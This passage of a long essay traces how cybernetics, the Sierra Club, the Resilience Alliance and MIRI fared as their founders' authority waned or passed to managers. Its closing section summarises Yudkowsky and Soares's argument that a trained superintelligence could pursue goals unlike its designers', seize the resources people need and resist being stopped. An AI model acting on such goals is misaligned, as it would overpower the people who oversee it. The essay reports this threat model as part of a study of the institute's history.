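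Lettvin's denial is the only one, and he belonged to the accused group, so it is not independent evidence. But he had pointed to the family before the biography appeared. In *Warren and Walter* he blamed a "personal misunderstanding" that the Wiener family had worked up into a violent rift. In 1998 he added that the Wieners' host in Mexico had explained the affair years later, and that Wiener was as much a victim as anyone, but he refused to tell the story. There is fairly good evidence, then, that something said within the family prompted the letter. Whether the accusation was true is a separate question.

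Other explanations account for less of the break. In about 1947, Pitts lost a manuscript Wiener was working on, and Lettvin took the blame and left for Chicago, but three years later Wiener helped to bring Lettvin back. Davis describes Wiener as jealous of his reputation and prone to severe psychological ups and downs. This may explain why the break was so sudden and complete, but not what set it off.

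A quarrel over ideas is the least likely cause. Between 1944 and 1951 Pitts moved from logic towards the statistical problems that interested Wiener, and McCulloch had given up his professorship to study with Wiener. McCulloch lost interest in Wiener's kind of mathematics only after 1952.

The break harmed Pitts most. He had been developing a theory of large, randomly connected networks in three dimensions, and in 1951 he proposed a way to test it. Lettvin would isolate a slab of an animal's cortex, stimulate one edge through many electrodes and record at the other. Pitts hoped to use the relation between the two sets of signals to measure how densely the slab was connected. The experiment was extremely difficult, and after the break Pitts destroyed all the work he had done under Wiener. He gradually stopped writing and withdrew from his friends, and he died in a rented room in 1969. According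 to Davis, McCulloch went through a long depression.

Yet the group kept its laboratory and continued its research without Wiener, the mathematician its members had come to work with. In 1955 it published maps of electrical activity in the spinal cord, which had taken several people close to a year to calculate by hand. Its best-known paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, followed in 1959 and showed that the frog's eye analyses what it sees before sending signals to the brain. McCulloch and Pitts were among its authors.

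### Refusing military money

After the war Wiener resolved to do no more research connected with the military, and according to Davis he kept to this rigidly. Late in 1946 he refused to let Boeing see his classified wartime report on prediction, although he generally believed that scientific information should be open. Most mathematicians respected his choice but carried on as before. The FBI took an interest in him during the McCarthy years, and a press notice in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"* links the government's attention to his interest in Soviet cybernetics.

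It is hard to say how much money the refusal cost Wiener himself. He kept his professorship, and mathematics needs little equipment. The refusal mattered more to anyone who might have looked to him for a laboratory or a salary, because the armed forces paid for much of the research in this area. When Lettvin wanted to equip a small laboratory at a state hospital, before the move to MIT, McCulloch got von Neumann to persuade the Office of Naval Research to give Lettvin $5,000. Wiener could hardly have asked for such a favour without abandoning his principle. Frickel and Gross's second proposition, that movements need access to jobs and research funds, suggests that his stand made him a weaker patron, however much people admired it.

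### A name chosen to avoid a founder

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues proposed a summer research project on "artificial intelligence". It took place in 1956 with $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, and the field kept the name. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him.

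McCarthy started a neighboring field while Wiener was still alive, whereas outsiders often wait for a field's star to die before entering it. If McCarthy's account is right, Wiener's authority helped to drive away a talented newcomer who did not share his approach. However, McCarthy was writing from memory more than thirty years later, and he said that avoiding cybernetics was only one of his reasons. In the same review, he criticized historians for neglecting old grant proposals and funding agencies' memoranda, which would also be a better test of his own account.

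McCarthy and his colleagues also thought that the way to artificial intelligence was to program computers, while Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby, he wrote, had thought in terms of building machines. Minsky told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas, but he acknowledged the influence of McCulloch and Pitts. Lettvin also places Minsky in McCulloch's circle. The founders of AI therefore kept their distance from Wiener more than from cybernetics as a whole.

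They also took the money that Wiener refused. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider complained that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, offered him an office and a budget to fix this, and he counted AI among the relevant subjects. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its supporters had needed to convince committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers.

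### What came after Wiener

The American Society for Cybernetics dates from 1964, the year Wiener died. Its founders included a CIA officer, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission and an IBM employee, none of whom had belonged to the original Macy group. The society inherited the name and subject of cybernetics but not anyone's authority, and it still holds conferences and publishes.

Soviet cybernetics got its authority from the state and did not depend on Wiener, though he was an honoured guest there. Soviet writers had denounced the field as a bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but after Stalin's death in 1953, mathematicians and military computer specialists made it officially respectable. The Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics in 1959 under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, and the Communist Party put cybernetics into its 1961 programme. Official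 favour made the label useful to researchers in many disciplines, including linguists and geneticists, which stretched its meaning even further than in the West.

Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory, which opened at the University of Illinois on 1 January 1958, came closest to being an American successor. Von Foerster had edited the Macy proceedings, and according to the university he essentially continued the conferences at the laboratory (Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*). He gave Ashby a permanent post. His staff built the Numarete, a device that counted the objects in front of it using many simple units working in parallel, like a network of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. They also studied white blood cells, world population and the theory of self-organizing systems.

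The laboratory's money came from outside the university. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists 25 grants, 17 of them from the armed forces, including 15 from the Air Force. The laboratory's intellectual life depended on von Foerster to a similar degree. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a frequent guest, could not remember anything like a general meeting. Von Foerster talked to every group and understood them all, but the groups did not always understand each other.

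The laboratory lost its Air Force money first. In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller follows the decline through letters between the von Foersters and their friends, the philosopher Gotthard Günther and his wife. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, two civilian officials at the Air Force's research office, had supported this kind of work for years. Both lost their positions around the end of 1969, when the office closed their directorate. Around the same time, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research money to projects with a direct military use. Its backers wanted to restrain the armed forces during the Vietnam War, but it took funding from laboratories whose work had no military purpose.

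By the summer of 1970 von Foerster was travelling to Washington nearly every other week to look for new patrons. Two years later he had one assistant left and was paying her himself. The National Science Foundation did not fund a 1972 proposal for $917,841 over four years to build a computer system that citizens could question in ordinary language. One anonymous reviewer of the laboratory's late proposals called the plan "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The last grant came from a small foundation in San Francisco, for a project budgeted at $16,000.

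Von Foerster decided to retire in 1974. When he told his head of department, he heard what he took to be a sigh of relief. He had no successor, and the laboratory closed in 1976. Ten years later, Müller notes, an interviewer reported that nobody at the university remembered it.

Müller concludes that the decline was due to "a lack of funding only", while von Foerster tended to blame himself. Müller's own evidence points to other causes as well. The university had already called von Foerster to a hearing over a student publication that parents considered obscene. Reviewers turned down his proposals for different reasons. A physiologist doubted that the machines could cope with human perception, a computer specialist wanted another programming language, and a social scientist could not see the social benefit. The loss of Air Force funding was the immediate cause of the closure, but the laboratory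 had few supporters in any established field who might have replaced it.

### The quarrel and the other causes

Wiener's break with McCulloch destroyed the plan to join Wiener's mathematics to the study of the brain, and it ruined Pitts. Conway and Siegelman think it also doomed cybernetics as a unified field, and Brown reports this view without objection. The timing gives it some support, since the Macy meetings ended within two years. But cybernetics as a whole still had meetings, money and recruits for more than fifteen years. Von Foerster's laboratory had its best years in the decade after 1958, and McCulloch helped build it up by recommending Günther.

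The historian Ronald Kline puts more weight on scope. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes his 2015 book as arguing that cybernetics suffered from being "too many things at once", including a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword and a theory of automation. This explanation fits both the quarrel between Ashby and Bigelow and the reviewers of 1972. It does not explain the early success of cybernetics, because the same breadth had brought anthropologists and mathematicians together in 1946.

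AI also depended on military money and faced the Mansfield Amendment, but it survived, so funding does not explain everything either. By then AI researchers had their own laboratories and students within computer science, a growing discipline with jobs. Von Foerster's laboratory did almost no teaching in its first decade. It paid students to work on research projects but had no course of study of its own. At MIT, Lettvin saw how much students working between disciplines depended on the judgement of established departments. A young mathematician began a thesis on Lettvin's idea that the branching of a nerve fibre could decode the timing of its signals. The mathematics department stopped the project because the result was too uncertain, and the student left. About twenty years later, the department of electrical engineering and computer science awarded another student a doctorate for work on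 a different form of the same problem.

The pull of the disciplines therefore seems the strongest explanation of why cybernetics dissolved, with the loss of military patrons determining when its main American laboratory closed. It also explains where the ideas went. Von Foerster's theories, which engineers had rejected, spread among family therapists in California and later reached management consultants and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Much of what Wiener would have called cybernetics now belongs to artificial intelligence (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2016), the name McCarthy chose. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which descend remotely from McCulloch and Pitts's switches. Mathematicians still use the Wiener process and Wiener measure, though when Davis assumed in 2005 that his readers would know who Wiener was, a colleague warned him that the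 younger ones knew the name only as an adjective.

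## Environmentalism: Carson, Brower, Muir and the Resilience Alliance

Cybernetics dissolved into other disciplines after its leaders quarrelled. American environmentalism also lost leaders, who died, were dismissed or were disgraced, yet it grew into a mass movement supported by permanent organizations and laws. Those leaders worked in very different settings. Rachel Carson wrote books, David Brower ran a member-controlled club, and the ecologist C. S. Holling led a small circle of researchers.

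### The campaign against DDT without Carson

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and writer, published *Silent Spring* in September 1962. She argued that DDT, a cheap and long-lasting insecticide, and similar chemicals were killing birds and fish and could endanger people. The chemical industry attacked her, but President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in May 1963. When she died in April 1964, after years of cancer, farmers could still legally spray DDT, and she left no organization to run the campaign.

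Some of the strongest evidence against DDT appeared only after Carson's death. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that the eggshells of peregrine falcons and other birds of prey had become thinner since the late 1940s, when DDT came into wide use. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported similar changes in American birds a year later. Thin shells explained why birds that had not died of poisoning still failed to raise young. In May 1969 the Sierra Club Bulletin, the magazine of a Californian conservation club, described 320 new pelican nests on Anacapa Island, only 19 of which contained eggs.

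In 1966 Victor Yannacone, a Long Island lawyer, sued the county's mosquito commission to stop it spraying DDT, and local scientists such as Charles Wurster supplied the evidence. In 1967 the group founded the Environmental Defense Fund, which then used a Wisconsin procedure that let citizens ask the state to rule on whether a substance polluted its waters. The hearings, which opened in December 1968, exposed DDT's defenders to cross-examination, and in 1970 the examiner ruled that DDT was a pollutant. By the spring of 1969, according to the Sierra Club Bulletin, opponents were also challenging DDT before public bodies in Michigan, New York and California, and Sweden had become the first country to ban it.

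The fund, the Sierra Club and other groups petitioned the federal government that October. They were dissatisfied with the response and went to the appeals court in Washington, which in January 1971 ordered the new Environmental Protection Agency to begin formal proceedings against DDT. The agency heard 125 witnesses over seven months. Its hearing examiner recommended allowing the remaining uses of DDT to continue, but the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, ended nearly all of them in June 1972.

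The campaign against DDT did not need anyone to inherit Carson's authority. A court case needs a plaintiff and witnesses, and Wurster could testify about eggshells whether or not the public had heard of him. Carson's book had made the public care about the issue, and it stayed in print. The campaigners also had an easier target than she did, because American use of DDT had been falling since 1959 as insects became resistant to it.

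### Brower builds a national organization

Brower (1912–2000) depended on an organization in a way Carson never did. The naturalist John Muir and his friends had founded the Sierra Club in 1892 to protect California's mountains. Brower, a climber from Berkeley, joined in 1933 and became its first executive director in 1952. He was a founder only in the sense that the club became a large national organization under him. According to Sports Illustrated's *Brower Power Awaits the Verdict* (1969), the club had 7,000 members and a budget of $75,000 when he took over. By 1969 its budget was nearly $3 million, and its membership passed 77,500 that spring.

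Brower achieved this growth through publicity. The Sierra Club published large books of wilderness photographs, made films and bought full-page newspaper advertisements. In 1966 it ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* against a plan to dam the Grand Canyon, with coupons for readers to send to the president and Congress. Within 24 hours, the Internal Revenue Service delivered a letter by hand, warning that gifts to the club might no longer be tax-deductible. The law barred charities from devoting a "substantial part" of their activity to influencing legislation. The club replied that its campaign against the dams was only a small part of its work, but it lost its appeal in August 1968.

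Brower turned the club's loss of tax deductibility into publicity. In his 1990 memoir, quoted in The Seattle Times' *Environmental titan David Brower dies* (2000), he called the backlash against the IRS probably one of the important factors in stopping the dams. The loss also made the club more dependent on ordinary members, who paid annual dues of $9 in 1968 and had much less reason than wealthy donors to care about a deduction.

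The club's finances were weak even before that. Schrepfer (1992), in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, finds that the club ran small deficits in all but two of the years from 1953 to 1964. Spending began to exceed income again in late 1966 because of the Grand Canyon campaign. Brower had spent the club's money largely at his own discretion until September, when the board began requiring a signed purchase order for any spending over $500 and its own approval for book and film projects costing more than $2,000.

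### Diablo Canyon

Schrepfer thinks the board had become less willing to tolerate Brower's habits partly because of a dispute about a nuclear power station. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company had bought land for the station at Nipomo Dunes, a stretch of California coast that the club wanted as a park. William Siri, the club's president and a biophysicist who considered nuclear power safe, negotiated privately with the company. The company would not build at the dunes if the club accepted a plant at nearby Diablo Canyon.

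The board agreed in May 1966 by nine votes to one, with two abstentions, after hearing the canyon described as a "treeless slot". Neither Siri nor the local member who supported him had been inside the canyon. Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, had photographs of large oaks and rich tide pools there. Brower had asked only for more time in May, but Litton's photographs and warnings about reactor safety from another director, Frederick Eissler, persuaded him to oppose the plant.

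Both sides had a principled case. Brower's allies objected that the board had bargained away land it knew nothing about. His critics answered that the club had given its word and that an employee could not campaign against his employers' decision. Opponents of the plant forced a referendum. George Marshall, the club's president, wrote in the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967) that this was the first time in 75 years that members had reviewed a board action, and complained that only about 0.2% of them had signed the petition. The members upheld the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Schrepfer interprets the result more as a vote for the club's integrity and credibility than as a judgment on nuclear power.

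Brower's side recovered in April 1968, when its candidates won four seats and, with them, a majority on the board. That December the board voted to oppose the plant and to ask the members for their approval. Meanwhile, three directors, including the photographer Ansel Adams, an old friend of Brower's, had formally accused Brower of unlawfully trying to divert club funds, refusing to accept the board's authority and being financially irresponsible. According to the Sierra Club Bulletin (1968), the board voted nine to three to reject any suggestion that he had sought personal benefit, and it referred the other charges for further inquiry.

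At the same meeting, the directors tried to split Brower's job in two. They created the post of administrative vice president for a professional manager, so that Brower could concentrate on conservation and publishing. This division closely resembled Toth's distinction between a leader who attracts followers and one who organizes them. Brower half agreed, telling Sports Illustrated that he might need someone to "smooth the waves I make". He also admitted that he had failed to keep the board informed.

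### The members decide

Brower took leave in early 1969 to run for the board with a slate of allies. In the next president's message in the Sierra Club Bulletin (1969), Edgar Wayburn, a candidate on the other side, called it the club's first full-scale partisan election and regretted the mud-slinging. He told Sports Illustrated that he knew the value of "a prophet or saint leading the legions of the righteous". He dismissed the charge that Brower was bankrupting the club but objected to Brower's "end runs around the board".

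The biologist Paul Ehrlich, an ordinary member of the Sierra Club, made the most radical argument for Brower. He said he would accept an even chance that Brower would destroy the club, because without action within five years there would be no environment left for it to exist in. If Ehrlich was right, the club's survival was a poor measure of success. But his argument depended on the five-year deadline, and he gave no weight to anything the club might do after it.

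Members returned about 43,800 ballots, equal to more than half the club's membership. Five seats were open. Wayburn came first with 28,120 votes, and Brower came sixth with 16,253, from roughly 37% of the valid ballots. Members also rejected the new policy against the Diablo Canyon plant by 30,579 votes to 10,346. On the same ballot, they approved a dues increase by 33,989 to 8,116. Many of those who voted against Brower must therefore have been willing to pay higher dues to a club he no longer led.

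Brower resigned on 3 May. According to his *Farewell Speech* (Brower, 1969), he had sent the board a compromise plan the week before, offering to work under restrictions if the directors wished. He told them that he did not believe he could be effective that way and would not want such limits imposed on any successor. The board accepted his resignation and praised him for involving the public more than anyone else had. Tom Turner, his assistant, recalls in *An Archdruid's Exit* that he lost his own job the next day.

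### Why the club survived

Michael McCloskey, a lawyer who had been the Sierra Club's conservation director since 1966, took over from Brower. Many journalists expected the club to collapse. In *Taking Over*, a chapter of his memoir, McCloskey (2005) credits its survival to "incredible growth" in membership, which rose from 79,000 in February 1969 to 131,000 at the end of 1971. Income from books fell sharply for a time, but income from members more than doubled.

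McCloskey attributes the surge in membership largely to news coverage before the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of demonstrations and teaching in April 1970. The club had no organized programme for recruiting members at the time. Brower could also take some of the credit, because his campaigns had made the club's name familiar to people who wanted to join an environmental group.

The club's constitution also helped. Brower's allies had won their majority in 1968 through the same electoral process by which they lost it in 1969, so they could hardly deny the result's legitimacy. The new board could also show that it had removed Brower without abandoning the cause. It resolved unanimously to pursue conservation "without pause", and the club testified to congressional committees 19 times in McCloskey's first six weeks. The club's income came from tens of thousands of people, so it did not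 depend on a few patrons as von Foerster's laboratory did.

McCloskey resembles Toth's organizer, except that he could not make Brower, the lost leader, into a symbol, because Brower was alive and about to become a competitor. McCloskey decided to "venerate our founder, John Muir, instead". Muir had died in 1914, so he could not disagree with the board. McCloskey put a quotation from Muir on the letterhead and photographs of him on the walls, and the club began to celebrate Muir's birthday.

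### Friends of the Earth

In his resignation speech, Brower rejected the idea of a splinter group and promised an organization that would add to the existing ones. He founded Friends of the Earth with Donald Aitken and Gary Soucie, and it was incorporated on 11 July 1969, according to the Online Archive of California. McCloskey thought it was exactly the splinter group Brower had promised not to create. Friends of the Earth opposed nuclear power and economic growth more strongly than the Sierra Club did, and Brower said he meant it to make the club "appear reasonable". It soon had sister organizations abroad.

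The rival organization gave Brower's supporters somewhere to go and gave him a platform for lobbying his old employer. In 1972 he urged the club's directors to support a five-year halt to new nuclear plants in California, but they declined to take a position. The board came out against new reactors in early 1974, after federal hearings had revealed that emergency cooling systems had never been tested in a working reactor and geologists had found a fault about two and a half miles from Diablo Canyon. Less than five years after Brower's defeat, the club had adopted much of the policy he had wanted, although new evidence probably did more to persuade it than he did.

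Brower also lost control of Friends of the Earth, which he had founded. Its board removed him in 1984 during a dispute over money and staff, then reinstated him. The next year a majority of the board voted to move the headquarters from San Francisco to Washington, which he opposed, and the members supported the majority in a referendum. He left the board in 1986 after what CBS News called a battle for control. Brower worked badly with boards, even one he had created himself, so the caution of older Sierra Club leaders was probably not the only cause of his earlier conflict there.

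Brower remained popular with the Sierra Club's members. They elected him to its board in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, and in his last election he received 15,000 more votes than the next candidate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A modern Thoreau with sharp elbows*. He resigned from the board again in 2000, the year he died. Because its board was elected, the club could take executive power away from him and still keep a place for him as a critic.

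An organized group can use open elections to take over an organization. In 2004, candidates who wanted the Sierra Club to campaign for immigration control ran for its board. They lost heavily after more than 22% of the club's 757,000 members voted, casting a record number of ballots, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Turnout has since fallen. The club's *Board of Directors Election 2026* (2026) lists 41,285 valid ballots out of 548,072 sent, or 7.5%. That is fewer votes than members cast in 1969, when the club was about a seventh of its current size. A determined faction could now win with the support of far less than a majority of the members.

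### The reassessment of Muir

McCloskey's choice of Muir as the club's symbol caused trouble half a century later. In July 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, the Sierra Club's executive director, Michael Brune, published *Pulling Down Our Monuments*, a statement on the club's history. He wrote that Muir had made derogatory comments about Black and Indigenous people that drew on racist stereotypes, though his views "evolved later in his life". Muir had also been friends with Henry Fairfield Osborn, who helped found the American Eugenics Society after Muir's death.

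Brune made more serious charges against other early leaders. David Starr Jordan, a director while Muir was president, had campaigned for forced sterilization. Until at least the 1960s, new members needed a sponsor, and some sponsors screened out people of colour. Brune apologized and promised that leaders of colour would make up a majority of the team making the club's main decisions. He also said that, if the board approved, the club would shift $5 million over the next year to its staff of colour and its environmental and racial justice work.

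The club published a selection of members' replies below the statement. Mike Horn, a Native American ecologist and a member for most of 35 years, welcomed the apology and said he had long known of Muir's racism. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson replied that Muir had harshly described a group of Native Americans but regretted it in his next journal entry, and had later judged the values of Native cultures superior to those of white society. Others complained of guilt by association, and two said they would not renew their membership. One member thought all members should vote on what to do about Muir's legacy.

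Some of the club's leaders also objected. Aaron Mair, its first Black president, said that Brune had not consulted him or the other Black directors. In 2021 Mair and two other club leaders, Chad Hanson and Mary Ann Nelson, defended Muir in *Who Was John Muir, Really?*, an essay in the *Earth Island Journal*. The journal belongs to the Earth Island Institute, another organization that Brower founded.

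Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as how far Muir's views changed and how close he was to Osborn. The rest is about what purpose a founder serves. A university can take a name off a lecture theatre without losing students, but the Sierra Club had used Muir to attract and keep dues-paying members. It could lose those who had joined because of him, but he was also the reason others, such as Horn, had felt unwelcome.

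Brune left the Sierra Club in 2021 after 11 years. Ben Jealous, a former head of the civil rights organization NAACP, became executive director in 2023. He cut jobs to reduce a deficit, and the staff union opposed the cuts. In August 2025 the board dismissed Jealous, saying that a review of his conduct had given it cause. Jealous replied that the facts did not support the decision and contested it under his employment contract. Loren Blackford, a former president of the club, replaced him and was still executive director in 2026.

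The main evidence that the statement about Muir caused these troubles is their timing. The club also had budget and staff problems, and the board gave Jealous's conduct as its reason for dismissing him. The club sent out 548,072 ballots in 2026, compared with a membership of 757,000 in 2004, but these figures do not show when the decline happened or why people left. As in 1969, an elected board could replace the executive director while the organization kept working.

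### A research group on an island

The Resilience Alliance shows how a small group of scientists can depend on a leader without giving them formal power. It formed around the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling (1930–2019). In a 1973 paper, Holling distinguished two properties that ecologists had often confused: stability, which is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience, which is how much disturbance it can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system.

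One of his main examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically kills large areas of Canadian forest. Spraying protects the trees in the short term, but it also preserves the large, continuous stand of mature trees that the budworm needs, so an outbreak can begin whenever the spraying stops. Managers who aim only for stability can therefore make a forest less resilient.

Holling and colleagues from ecology, economics and other fields set up the Resilience Alliance in 1999. The sociologists John Parker and Edward Hackett studied it over several years and published the results in 2012 as *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements*. They built on Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific/intellectual movements and asked how emotions affect the way researchers come up with new ideas and deal with scepticism.

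Parker and Hackett's answer centres on the group's meetings, which were short, intense and often held on islands or in other remote places. Seclusion kept members together and away from their usual duties. Working, eating and talking together built trust, which let them risk offering ideas that were half-formed or outside their own discipline. When such an idea worked, the excitement strengthened their attachment to the group and gave them confidence to defend it against sceptical outsiders. Parker and Hackett conclude that these bursts of collaboration drove both the group's creative work and the wider movement for resilience research.

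The same closeness had drawbacks. Science needs criticism, and Parker and Hackett found that the emotions that helped the group create ideas also made scepticism more likely and harder to manage. After its early success, the group needed younger researchers to replace its ageing founders and people from more fields to spread its ideas, but these newcomers had not been at the early meetings that built its trust. Parker and Hackett warned that greater size and diversity could erode the emotional culture behind the group's first successes.

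The study covered one successful group, with no comparison group that also met on islands but achieved little. It therefore cannot show how much of the creativity came from seclusion and how much came from choosing talented people who already liked each other. It also ended before Holling died, so it provides no evidence of how his death affected the group.

By the time Holling died in August 2019, researchers could learn and use his ideas without having met him. *Conservation Ecology*, the journal he had started in 1997, had been renamed *Ecology and Society* and had other editors. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, which his colleague Carl Folke helped found in 2007, employed and trained people in the field. These were ordinary forms of routinization, and they could pass on the budworm model and the definition of resilience more easily than the trust members had built at the early meetings.

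## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped start the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and has never left. He became chair of its board in 2023 and still speaks for it, but other people have run it for most of its history, and it has changed its strategy more than once. MIRI is therefore a useful case for studying how much of a founder's authority can pass to managers while the founder is still present.

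### A founder who changed his mind

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was about 20, and he wanted to build a machine smarter than people as quickly as possible because he assumed a smarter machine would be more moral. When he studied how to make such a machine good, a problem he called "Friendly AI", he decided this assumption was completely wrong. A machine could be far more intelligent than people and pursue a goal that left no room for them. From about 2003 the institute worked on what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

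In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He posted almost daily for long periods, on probability, errors of reasoning, philosophy, physics and the danger of AI. Readers call these essays the Sequences. In 2009 he moved them to a new website, LessWrong, where readers could post their own essays and vote on each other's. From 2010 to 2015 he published a long online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero approaches magic as a scientist would. MIRI now describes building such communities as its main work from about 2006 to 2012.

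Some of Yudkowsky's teaching does not depend on him. One of his best-known tutorials uses a medical test to explain Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 also test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer (80 in 1,030), which is much lower than most people guess.

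Anyone who can follow the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem can teach it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and others founded in 2012, built workshops around techniques for thinking more clearly. But using the theorem requires a starting probability, which screening records provide for breast cancer. No such records exist for the arrival of machines smarter than people, so the answer depends heavily on the judgement of whoever sets up the problem. Readers had most reason to rely on Yudkowsky's judgement on this question.

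Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in the community, makes a broader version of this criticism in *EA Safety* (2026). He argues that rationalists and effective altruists are good at expressing uncertainty inside a model, by saying that they are 60% rather than 80% confident, but much worse at doubting the model itself. He thinks their methods leave basic premises unquestioned, such as which problems deserve priority and who is entitled to decide.

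### Five chief executives

The institute also found staff, donors and eventually managers through the essays and the website. Five people have held the top executive job for more than a brief period, under various titles.

| Chief executive | Took over in | What the institute mainly did under them |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Emerson | 2004 | Raised money and started public conferences on AI |
| Michael Vassar | 2009 | Ran the conferences and recruited supporters |
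| Luke Muehlhauser | 2011 | Improved its management, then turned to mathematical research |
| Nate Soares | 2015 | Pursued technical research until its main programme failed |
| Malo Bourgon | 2023 | Turned to policy and public communication |

Each handover transferred control of staff, budgets and daily work, but not Yudkowsky's position as the institute's leading thinker, because none of the departing managers had held it. He stayed on as a researcher throughout.

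The managers still influenced the institute's direction. Under Muehlhauser, it sold its conference and its old name, took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on what it called Agent Foundations, mathematical work on how an idealized reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, especially when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017, under Soares, MIRI added projects that involved much more engineering. It kept most of the results private, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner.

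In December 2020 Soares, MIRI's chief executive, wrote that this second effort had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to go on. He judged the institute's largest research programme by his own and the founder's confidence in it, and closed it without mentioning any outside review. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around that time, and its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

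### What changed hands in 2023

MIRI tried out new leaders from February 2023, made the change official in June and announced it in October. Bourgon, the longest-serving employee after Yudkowsky, moved up from chief operating officer to chief executive. Soares became president and kept his seat on the board. Yudkowsky replaced Edwin Evans as board chair, and Evans remained a member.

MIRI said it gave Yudkowsky the chair to reflect the "de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategy. Soares called his handover to Bourgon "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had managed the institute day to day for years. The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each a budget for research he favoured, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as a whole.

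Bourgon's appointment as chief executive was a real succession, though only to Soares's job. Bourgon later said that Soares had definitely been in charge until then and had strongly influenced the organization's mood. Morale was low. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they cared about most and were open about their despair. Bourgon thought it had been hard on the organization to have both its founder and its chief executive feel that way, and he hoped to be better at encouraging people. Soares agreed that Bourgon was better placed to use the political openings that had appeared over the previous year.

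Yudkowsky's change of title reversed Weber's charisma of office, in which a person gains authority by holding an office. MIRI instead adjusted the office to fit a man who already had the authority. Bourgon now answered to a board that Yudkowsky chaired and that included Bourgon's own predecessor, but he did not join it himself. The Sierra Club's directors had also tried to relieve Brower of administrative duties in 1968, but they kept the power to dismiss him.

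Dividing the money into three budgets was a sensible precaution when nobody knew which research would work, and it meant that Soares and Bourgon did not have to follow Yudkowsky's preferences. But the board had tied the money to three individuals, and a later chief executive could not simply inherit Yudkowsky's sense of which problems were worth solving.

MIRI handed over its management in 2023 and put its founder's authority on record. Recording informal power helps staff and donors learn who is responsible for what. It also matters for oversight, because a board can vote out its chair but has no such control over a popular writer's influence. A clear test of Bourgon's authority would be a major decision he made against Yudkowsky's wishes. The turn to policy did not test it, because Yudkowsky and Soares had already given up on solving the technical problem in time.

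### From research to public warning

MIRI adopted the new strategy for two reasons. First, its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was far too slow to prevent disaster. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Second, after ChatGPT appeared, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected.

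In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs. He wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it, and critics still quote that line against him. By MIRI's account, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

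Early in 2024 Bourgon set out three objectives. The first was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, the second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, and the third was research. One staff member dissented in the same announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength, and expected technical evidence aimed at government scientists and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

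The timing fits Barisione's point that a crisis can activate charisma. Yudkowsky reached his largest audiences from 2023 onwards, more than two years after Soares wrote that the institute's main research programme had largely failed. AI had advanced by then, which made his old warning look far less eccentric.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

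The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing an AI rather than crafting it. They argue that good performance in training does not reveal what the system will pursue in new circumstances. If it became much more capable than people and pursued goals even slightly different from theirs, it could take the resources they need to live. People would be unable to stop it and would not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the AI race by treaty, and MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book.

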